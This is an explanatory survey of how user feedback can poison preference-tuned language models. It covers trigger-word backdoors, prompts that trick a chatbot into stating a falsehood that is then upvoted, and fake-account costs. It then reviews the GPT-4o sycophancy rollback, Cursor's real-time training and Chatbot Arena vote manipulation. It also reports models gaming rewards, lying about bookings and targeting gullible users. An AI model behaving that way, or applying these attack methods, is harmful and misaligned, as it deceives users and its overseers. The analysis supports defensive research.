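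Earlier attacks on preference tuning assumed an attacker with more access. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator, someone paid to compare responses, who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the harmful response as the better one. The trained model then complies with harmful requests from anyone who includes the word. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger is called a backdoor. The attack worked on a model with 13 billion parameters when 5% of the data was poisoned, but Rando and Tramèr called the training method "surprisingly robust" to it, possibly because the method already has to tolerate honest annotators' mistakes.

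*RLHFPoison* (2023) also studied annotators, who in this case flipped their rankings of responses. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which Hilel and colleagues cite, attackers who controlled both the prompts and the responses made a model more positive about subjects they chose. The attacker in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was closer to an ordinary user and supplied only prompts. Poisoning 1% of the prompts made responses up to twice as toxic when a trigger word appeared.

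Since users can't write the responses they rate, the attacker first has to get the model to produce the falsehood.

### Getting the model to write the false statement

The attacker writes a prompt that contains one true and one false statement about the wag and asks the model to choose between them at random. In one of the paper's examples, the true statement is that Wag is a dog-walking app. If the model picks the true statement, the attacker can click thumbs-down. If it picks the false one, the attacker clicks thumbs-up, and the log then contains a conversation in which the model wrote that a wag is a jungle animal and a user liked the answer.

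Here the model only repeated something the user had given it, so the attack works only if the training also affects normal conversations in which somebody else asks what a wag is. Hilel and colleagues argue that this requires a prompt similar to the question that other people will ask. The model must also have a reasonable chance of writing the false statement, or the attacker will have nothing to upvote. But that chance shouldn't already be close to 1, because training could then do little to raise it.

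### Why an even chance teaches most

A simple model shows how the last two conditions work against each other. Suppose the chatbot picks the false statement with probability p = σ(θ) and the true one with probability 1 − p, where θ is a single number and σ is the same function as in the KTO loss. An upvote for the false statement moves θ in the direction that raises log p, and the slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p. The upvote therefore changes θ a lot if the false statement was unlikely and very little if it was nearly certain.

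But an unlikely statement rarely comes up. To get the expected update from one attempt, we multiply the chance of getting the false statement by what an upvote for it teaches:

expected update = p × (1 − p)

| Chance of the false statement (p) | Update from one upvote (1 − p) | Expected update per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
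| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |

An attempt changes the model about 25 times as much on average when the true and false statements are equally likely as when the probability p of the false statement is 1% or 99%. Also downvoting the true statement doubles the average effect at any p, because the true statement appears with probability 1 − p and a downvote for it moves θ by p.

Hilel and colleagues make the argument in words. The formula is not from their paper and is only an illustration, but it fits the loss functions they used. KTO weights each example by a function of r − z, and since both are 0 when training starts, every example starts with the same weight. DPO also gives every pair the same weight at the start, as *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) shows. In the simple model, a DPO pair moves θ by the same amount whatever p is, but the operator needs one response of each kind to make a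 pair. Two attempts produce such a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is again highest at p = 1/2.

An attacker might prefer a lower p if the operator limits how many ratings each account can contribute but not how many prompts it can send. At p = 0.1, collecting 200 upvotes takes about 2,000 prompts, compared with 400 at p = 0.5, but each upvote changes the model 1.8 times as much.

The simple model also treats the whole statement as one choice, while a real language model writes it piece by piece with both statements in its prompt. Once it has started on the false one, it mostly copies the rest. So the formula helps to explain why a random choice is a good way to teach a preference, but we need an experiment to find out whether the model will later describe a jungle animal to someone whose prompt never mentions a jungle.

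### Multiple-choice results

Hilel and colleagues used KTO to tune Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses, and represented feedback from honest users.

They then gave the model questions about wags with two possible answers and counted how often it assigned the false one a higher probability. This happened 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's prompts also included the question that other users would ask, the figure was 65%. An attacker who could write the responses directly got 97%. Being limited to prompts and clicks therefore reduced the effect by between a third and a half.

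The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60%. An operator whose trusted test set contained only such questions would have released the poisoned model.

The same method worked better with fake financial news. The model preferred the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards. The team attributed the initial 34% to a small model's tendency to make things up. With 10,000 ordinary examples in the training data, 100 poisoned ones were enough to reach 73%. (The 2025 version seems to attach the 73% to 1,000 poisoned examples, but that would fall outside its range of 75–87% for 250 to 1,000.) These averages are fairly reliable because the team repeated the training 60 times for each of four headlines in every configuration.

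### Open-ended answers

An attacker can easily pass a test that asks the model to choose between two answers, because the question supplies the false statement and the model only has to assign it a slightly higher probability than the alternative. When someone asks a chatbot about wags, they see the false statement only if the model produces it without being shown it first.

For the revised paper, the team also tested this, using GPT-4o to judge whether an answer showed signs of the poison. Answers about invented facts barely changed until 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, and even then GPT-4o judged only 16% of them to be poisoned answers. An attacker who supplies half the training data has far more influence than one person with a thumbs-up button, so by this measure the attack on facts mostly failed.

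The multiple-choice and open-ended tests aren't fully comparable, because the team trained the models differently. For the open-ended tests, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once. They did this to keep the model from collapsing under KTO. That suggests the multiple-choice settings could ruin a model's writing, which a company would presumably notice before release.

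After the team upvoted code that skipped a security check, 60% of the code the model wrote in the open-ended test was insecure. In the multiple-choice test from the 2025 version, the rate rose from at most 3% to 53%. That result took 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, so it doesn't support the paper's remark that a few hundred are enough. Code may be easier to poison than facts because the flaw is a small change to something the model can already write, whereas the wag is new to it.

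The attack was also much weaker under DPO, with 11% poisoned answers in the multiple-choice test and 5% in the open-ended one. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Hilel and colleagues write that the effects persist under both methods, so the vulnerability isn't specific to one loss function. The direction of the effect may be the same, but 11% is not far above the 5% at which the untouched model already chose the false statement about wags. A better-tuned attack on DPO might do more. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar gap between the two kinds of test when they poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset. The model learned the preference, but the answers it generated only partly reflected it.

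### What the simulation leaves out

A script, rather than a person using a chatbot, assembled the poisoned conversations, each with its intended response and rating. A real chatbot might refuse to follow the prompt, add its own comment or pick the same statement nearly every time.

The simulated honest users also probably influenced the model less than real users would. Their feedback came from UltraFeedback, which the team chose partly because Zephyr had already trained on it and more of it should hardly change the model. Real ratings would push the model in many directions at once, although few of them would concern wags.

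A commercial operator would probably combine ratings with other signals. Meta combined them with a separate safety reward, and OpenAI uses thumbs data as only one part of ChatGPT's training. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already have filters that stop the attack, but they don't know because companies disclose so little about this part of their work.

Some fairly basic filters should at least make the attack harder. Two hundred conversations that mention the same obscure animal and ask for a random choice would stand out in a search for near-duplicates, unless the attacker varied the wording a lot. The operator could also ignore ratings on responses that mostly copy text from the prompt, though this would lose honest ratings from people who paste in their own writing for light editing. A per-user cap of ten ratings would force the attacker to use 20 accounts instead of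 one, which would be a nuisance but still cheap if accounts cost anything like the $15 per thousand that one Hotmail defendant allegedly charged.

The size of the dataset also matters. Meta trained its reward model for hearts on a million examples. An attacker who needed to poison 10% of a dataset that size would have to supply 100,000 examples, and 200 poisoned examples would make up only 0.02% of it.

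### Number or share

A popular chatbot is fairly safe if an attacker needs to supply a certain share of the data, because every new honest user increases the number of examples the attacker must provide. Popularity gives no protection if a fixed number of examples is enough.

The best evidence that the number matters comes from pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which began normally and then contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after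 the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest models, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on example answers, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

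*PoisonBench* seems to point the other way. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, studied preference tuning itself. They edited the preferred responses in a public dataset to mention a name such as Tesla, added a trigger to the prompts, and varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, the results for Tesla fit the line

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is how often the model mentions Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the data. By this formula, the model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of its responses without any poison, 0.07% when the share is 0.1%, 0.25% when it is 1% and 4.5% when it is 3%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Their own formula suggests otherwise for this model, since the first tenth of a percent does almost nothing.

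The experiment can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more, because the dataset stayed the same size and both increased together. The choice of model made a far bigger difference. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average effect for four different names ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to 82 in another, and larger models weren't consistently safer.

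Souly and colleagues did separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data, but their setup differed from a feedback loop. Their attacker wrote entire documents or answers. They didn't test preference tuning or check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages of training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

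Counting the honest examples on the same subject as the poison may be more useful than measuring the poison's share of all the data. Kloft and Laskov's detector had a limit that depended on the attacker's share because every honest point pulled the average back toward where it started. An honest rating on a pasta recipe doesn't correct what a language model has learned about wags. No one else in the training data was discussing wags, so the attacker supplied 100% of the ratings on that subject, whatever their share of the total. Souly and colleagues' trigger was similar, in that clean text did not train the model to respond to it normally.

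*PoisonBench* offers some support for this. The attack made Llama-3-8B mention Tesla only 6 percentage points more often than a clean model did when the trigger was an everyday question, but 97 points more often when it was a word that looked out of place. Fu and colleagues suggest that triggers work better when they don't fit their surroundings. Another possible reason is that honest examples contained similar everyday phrases and taught the model to respond to them as usual.

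If this is right, an attacker needs a fixed number of examples for an obscure subject but a share of the ratings for a popular one. None of these studies tested this by varying how many honest users rate answers about the attacker's subject.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, is a theoretical analysis of how many samples an attacker needs to make a model behave in a chosen way. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), its results imply that an attacker who can only add examples may need a lot of them. The attack in the 2026 paper instead flips the labels on existing comparisons, and it needs only a few flips if the attacker selects the comparisons well. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a way to calculate the minimum number of flips.

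Chatbot users are in the weaker position because they can add their own ratings but can't flip anyone else's, which would take an insider or hijacked accounts. But planting one false claim about a wag is easier than controlling a model's behaviour in general, so this attacker may need less than the theory implies.

### Defences

Methods designed to handle careless rating mistakes don't do much against deliberately dishonest ratings. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO that allows for random labelling mistakes, against an attack that made responses less helpful and more harmful. The average damage was 28.6 points on their scale, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. IPO, a method less prone to overfitting, had the least damage, at 22.7. But the IPO model differed more from a clean model on prompts without the attack's trigger.

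Researchers have only recently begun to adapt preference tuning to withstand deliberate attacks on a fixed dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes this as a gap in earlier work and proposes versions of DPO that can tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. The operator still needs another way, such as a per-user cap, to keep the attacker below that limit.

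Inspecting the labels won't always help either. Jian and Yang poisoned a model that answers questions about images by changing only the images, too slightly for people to see. All the prompts, responses and preference labels were correct, so the poisoned dataset could pass a careful human review. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. The attacker had a copy of the original model and could submit complete pairs of responses, so a user couldn't do this with a thumbs-up button.

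An operator can avoid the problem by not using ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points to GRPO, a training method in which the model writes several answers and a fixed rule scores them. The training uses no outside preference labels, so there are none to poison. This suits mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, better than questions about animals. Code can also pass all its tests and still be insecure.

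The other main option is testing before release, provided that the attacker can't influence the tests. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines AI agents that write rules for themselves based on feedback and keep a new rule only if it improves their results on validation examples. When those examples were clean, the agents repeatedly wrote poisoned rules but never adopted one. When 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were also poisoned, the agents adopted a poisoned rule at every level. The experiment was small and tested written rules rather than changes to a model's weights, but it gives good reason to keep users' ratings out of the release decision.

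A higher test score doesn't prove that the training data is clean. Wu and colleagues built poisoned training data that improved a model's score on a public benchmark and also planted a backdoor. The data did both in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario they tried, and the backdoors worked at least 82% of the time.

No operator would think of adding a question about wags to a trusted test set, but the subject must appear in the feedback log, because the attacker's prompts have to resemble the question they want to poison. An operator could group the rated conversations by subject, find those where a few accounts supplied most of the ratings, and ask the old and new models about those subjects before release. Hilel and colleagues didn't test this, and an attacker with many accounts could make the ratings look less concentrated.

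### Attacks on commercial chatbots

Hilel and colleagues told major providers about the weakness but didn't try the attack on a commercial chatbot. An outsider would have trouble confirming a real attack, because they could see a false answer but not the ratings behind it, and chatbots also give many false answers when no one has attacked them. The operator has the logs but would have to suspect an attack before checking them.

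Some people want to corrupt AI systems. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI and found 3,312 that described some action against it. In communities devoted to the conflict over AI, the most common kinds of action targeted the material that companies gather from the web, for example by disguising images. Only 4.6% of all the actions involved data poisoning, and none of the study's ten categories was for false chatbot ratings.

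This is only weak evidence that people aren't organising thumbs-up campaigns. Zhang and colleagues found the posts mainly by searching for the names of known tools, and they estimate that the search caught only 2% of the actions in their leftover category. A thumbs-up campaign would probably fall into that category, because it doesn't need a tool.

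## Honest reactions as training signal: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Cursor's Composer

Honest users have changed a commercial chatbot through its thumbs-up button, whether or not anyone has poisoned one that way. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Cursor relies on its users even more, and can retrain its coding agent on their behaviour several times a day. Neither company has reported an attack, so the two systems give some idea of how much ordinary reactions can change a model.

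### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. According to OpenAI, which signals it uses and how it weights them affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users.

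Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI named several combined causes, and thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

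Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. As part of a New York Times investigation that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, they report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The two accounts are compatible. But OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from it.

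The update passed OpenAI's standard tests and did well in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known inside the company as HH, to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, which it later said was the wrong decision.

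The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which was the quickest way to limit the damage. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

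OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had both had the problem. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An operator who discovers poisoning late would face the same choice, since the last clean version may be much worse at everything else.

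ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The episode is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help change a model for all of them. It is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do, because many honest users like flattery and their clicks pushed the model in the same direction. A small group that wanted something unusual would have had far fewer clicks.

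### How a new signal changes the winner

A simple way to combine two reward signals is a weighted sum:

total = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

Here w is the share of the weight that goes to the thumbs signal. One user mockingly asked the updated ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Suppose the model is choosing between a frank answer to this question and a flattering one, with these made-up scores:

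| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Once the thumbs signal has more than 25% of the weight, the flattering answer gets a higher combined reward than the frank one, even though the frank answer's primary reward is still higher by the same margin.

This also suggests how a company could test every change separately and still get a bad result. Suppose two teams each add a signal with 15% of the weight, and both signals score answers the same way the thumbs signal does. With only one of them added, the frank answer scores higher, 0.725 to 0.645, but with both, the new signals have 30% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI's changes to memory and data weren't necessarily reward signals, but they could have helped flattering answers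 score higher in a similar way.

A much smaller weight is enough when the primary reward scores the answers almost equally. If the frank answer leads by 0.02 on the primary reward and trails by 0.6 on thumbs, the order reverses once w exceeds about 3%. This matters for poisoning because a reward model may score a false statement about an obscure subject almost as highly as a true one. Meta's heart-prediction model, for example, was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses.

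### Meta's three weights

In a published Meta experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with reward weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. They used a separate set of prompts for each reward instead of adding up the scores for a single answer, but the trade-off was similar. With a weight of 0.1, users left 9.7% more hearts and the average helpfulness score fell by 4%. With 0.3, they left 28% more and helpfulness fell by 16%.

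Han and colleagues suggest that future work instead optimise for hearts only among responses that already have a high helpfulness score. In the café example, if an answer needed a primary reward of at least 0.7, the flattering answer would lose no matter how many people liked it. This rule would also limit an attacker, but not when the true and false answers both meet the threshold.

Hearts are so rare that these percentages represent few clicks. Each version answered at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the version with no weight on hearts, 1,097 for the middle one and 1,280 for the last. An extra 97 hearts per million prompts was enough for a statistically significant difference.

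An attacker with a hundred fake hearts couldn't give them all to one version, because Meta assigned users to versions at random. Fake accounts that put hearts on everything would raise all three rates about equally. To favour one version, the attacker would have to recognise its style, or reward only the kind of message that it wrote more often than the others. Meta's calculation treated each prompt as independent, although one person can leave many hearts. Counting each user once would measure uncertainty more accurately and cap each user's influence on the test.

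### Praise and complaints

Training a model on user reactions doesn't reliably improve it, even when the users are honest. Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two small models towards responses that users had praised and away from those they had complained about. Vicuna-7B hardly improved on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, two-part questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which of two collections of conversations it was trained on. Mistral-7B improved on MT-Bench with both collections, but its WildBench score rose substantially with only one.

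To use what people had complained about, the team then gave a stronger model the conversation, including the complaint, and asked it for a better response. Training on these responses gave Vicuna its best MT-Bench scores. On WildBench, however, both models did better when trained on answers that the stronger model had written without seeing the complaint. This may be because WildBench questions are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

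Complaints may still be more trustworthy than praise. Models refused fewer than 3% of requests, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so people were mostly complaining about answers that really were unsatisfactory. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some of the praise was for successful jailbreaks. An operator could reasonably use complaints to find faults and be more careful about optimizing for praise.

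### Learning whom to flatter

A model can learn to please different users in different ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

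The result resembles a backdoor, except that the trigger came from the model's information about its users, not from an attacker. Williams and colleagues point out that people could also deliberately train a model to behave harmfully only with users who share their profile, for instance through ChatGPT's memory. They didn't test this. Such an attack would limit the damage to people who resemble the attackers, but would also hide it from everyone else.

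If a model behaves badly in 2% of conversations, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, because they contained nothing like the conversations that triggered it. Williams and colleagues recommend testing a model on the kinds of conversation it trained on, which only the operator can do.

Their countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much, but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In a booking task where the ticket-buying software always failed, the unfiltered model learned to claim it had made the booking. With the filter, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of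 the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, and the filter didn't catch this.

The experiment used an earlier generation of models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and none of the ratings came from real people. The GPT-4o update, about five months later, confirmed the less surprising part of the result, that training on what users like can make a model sycophantic. It didn't confirm the targeting, since the updated ChatGPT flattered users in general, including one who was joking about cereal.

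OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a group including psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests by then, but still had a commercial reason to favour what users liked.

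### Cursor's real-time training

Most companies train on user data in occasional large batches. In March 2026, Cursor described a much faster method for its coding agent, Composer, and called it real-time reinforcement learning. Cursor had already used a similar method for Tab.

The cycle begins when Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to people who let the software choose a model for them. The editor records how they respond, such as whether they keep Composer's changes or send an annoyed follow-up. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from these interactions, turns them into rewards, and uses these to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through automated tests, including its own CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts again. Each cycle takes about five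 hours.

The speed has a mathematical reason, which Jackson and colleagues explain for Tab. The training method estimates how to improve the model by observing its actions and the rewards they earn:

expected improvement = average of (reward × slope of the log probability of the action)

The estimate is correct only if the current model produced the actions. After an update, the old data comes from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the updated model to get fresh data.

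The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. People therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to ignore far fewer bad ones. Composer's gains were smaller. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

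These improvements are useful but modest. However, the first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they aren't independent evidence that the code was better.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

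Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call gets 0, so the broken call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The second method was harder to spot, because asking questions is often good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It began asking users to clarify their requests to put off risky edits. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

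Both the broken tool calls and the booking experiment show a danger in filtering training data. A discarded example carries no penalty, so a model that can influence which of its examples are discarded may learn to avoid penalties by triggering the filter.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, since people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The GPT-4o update shows that this condition can fail even when the ratings come from real users, who liked its answers at first. Bad code often fails when a programmer runs it, but someone who gets flattering advice may not find out for months that it was wrong.

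### What a five-hour cycle means for poisoning

Jackson and colleagues discuss a model that games its reward, but not users who game it. Outsiders therefore have to infer the risk of poisoning from the design, without knowing what defences Cursor has.

The clearest drawback of a five-hour cycle, which allows up to 34 releases a week, is that people have less time to look at each version. In OpenAI's case, the automated tests and the user ratings both missed the problem, and the only warning before release came from people who had spent time talking to the model. Cursor could still have staff try a version every few days, but they could hardly test every release thoroughly. If the automated tests compare each version only with the one before, poisoning in small steps might also get through, as it did with the network monitor.

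On the other hand, Cursor can repair a known fault quickly. It can train and release a corrected model in five hours, while OpenAI's rollback alone took about a day. Cursor also trains almost entirely on reactions to the current model, so when an attacker stops supplying poisoned data, it soon drops out of the training set. Honest users can then begin to undo its effect, but only on behaviour they encounter often. A quick repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to millions of people within two days, but a slight preference for one company's software library might go unnoticed for a month, by which time Cursor could have released more than 140 versions.

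The reward is also harder to fake than a thumbs-up. To make an edit look useful, an attacker has to start with a plausible project, let the agent work on it, and leave the result in place. This takes more effort and leaves more evidence, but a script could do much of the work. Running the agent is also affordable. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, lists prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, so a session with 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost about 12.5 cents.

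If a training cycle used 5 billion tokens, about 240 such sessions would make up 1% of the data and cost about $30. Supplying 1% of the data all day would cost a little over $140. These figures are rough, and nobody has published evidence on whether 1% would be enough to change Composer. Still, they suggest that cost alone wouldn't keep attackers out, and that Cursor would need other defences, such as per-user caps and checks for fake accounts.

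An attacker could also take advantage of how the rewards compare. In the simplified scheme for Tab, an accepted suggestion earns three times as much as a rejected one costs, so one fake acceptance cancels out three honest rejections. Suppose honest programmers would accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time, which is below the 25% at which Tab should show it. If fake accounts supply a share f of the reactions and always accept, the overall acceptance rate is

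0.2 × (1 − f) + f = 0.2 + 0.8f,

which passes 25% when f is just over 6%. Nobody could easily supply 6% of all Tab's reactions, but an attacker might manage it for code that uses one little-known library.

Cursor's plans could give fake reactions more influence. It is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be trained on data from far fewer people. In a team of 20, each programmer would supply about 5% of the reactions, so one hijacked account could matter a lot, though the members would at least be known employees rather than strangers. Cursor also expects agents to work for hours before a user responds. Each reaction would then be more informative because it would reflect a complete result, but there would be fewer reactions, so each fake one would count for more.

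### Later developments

Cursor's later announcements don't say whether it still trains on live reactions. For Composer 2.5, Cursor emphasised artificial tasks, using 25 times as many as for the previous version, and a method that inserts written hints at the point where the model went wrong. The model still found ways to cheat. In one task, it had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program, and it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with AI monitoring tools, which were still needed even though users didn't supply the reward for these tasks.

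Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model that the company trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. Training on such records gives users another way to influence the training data, though it differs from rewarding a model for live reactions.

In the same announcement, Cursor acknowledges a problem with CursorBench, one of the tests that Composer has to pass before release. An old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on the test. Cursor couldn't say how large the advantage was, and removed the data for future models. This shows that an operator has to keep test material out of the training data as well as choose good tests.

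Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had finished acquiring the company. The product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Cycles may get even shorter. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a model while people are using it and loads each update without a restart. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to follow its operator's rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. After training on only 100 scenarios, its success rate rose from 27% to 75%. The system reused each stored conversation for up to 50 updates. A system that learns this much from 100 scenarios could presumably also learn something false from a small number of dishonest rewards. In this experiment, an automatic checker assigned the rewards, so the hostile model could choose what to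 write but couldn't set the score. An operator who replaced the checker with thumbs-up clicks would lose that protection.

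## Public votes: Chatbot Arena and Community Notes

Some systems use votes from the public to train a small statistical model instead of a chatbot. The Chatbot Arena website ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write notes to go under misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Strangers can take part in both, but the operators guard against dishonest votes. Chatbot Arena hides the names of the models until after the vote, so that voters can't easily favour one of them. Community Notes shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

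### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and the site draws two models at random and shows their answers without names. The visitor votes for the better answer and then learns which models wrote them. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and predicts the result of a contest from the difference between two scores:

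chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

The 400 only sets the scale. A lead of 100 points means A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes it has collected.

An attacker can easily swap the ranks of two models with similar scores. Suppose there were only two models, 10 points apart, and the leader had won 514 of their 1,000 contests. Twenty-nine false votes for the other model would give it more wins than the leader. On Chatbot Arena, each model also has thousands of votes from contests with other models, so an attacker needs more than 29.

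### Recognising an anonymous model

The attacker first has to know which answer to vote for. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that the prompt "Who are you?" revealed the model's family or maker more than 90% of the time. However, Chatbot Arena already discards votes when an answer names a model.

The team did even better with a simple classifier that counted words, since models differ in their choice of words. They trained it on answers from 22 models to tell one model's answers from the rest, and with well-chosen prompts it was right more than 95% of the time. A classifier that used only the length of an answer was right 63–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that wanted to promote its own model might not need a classifier, because it could keep a log of the model's answers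 and look for a match.

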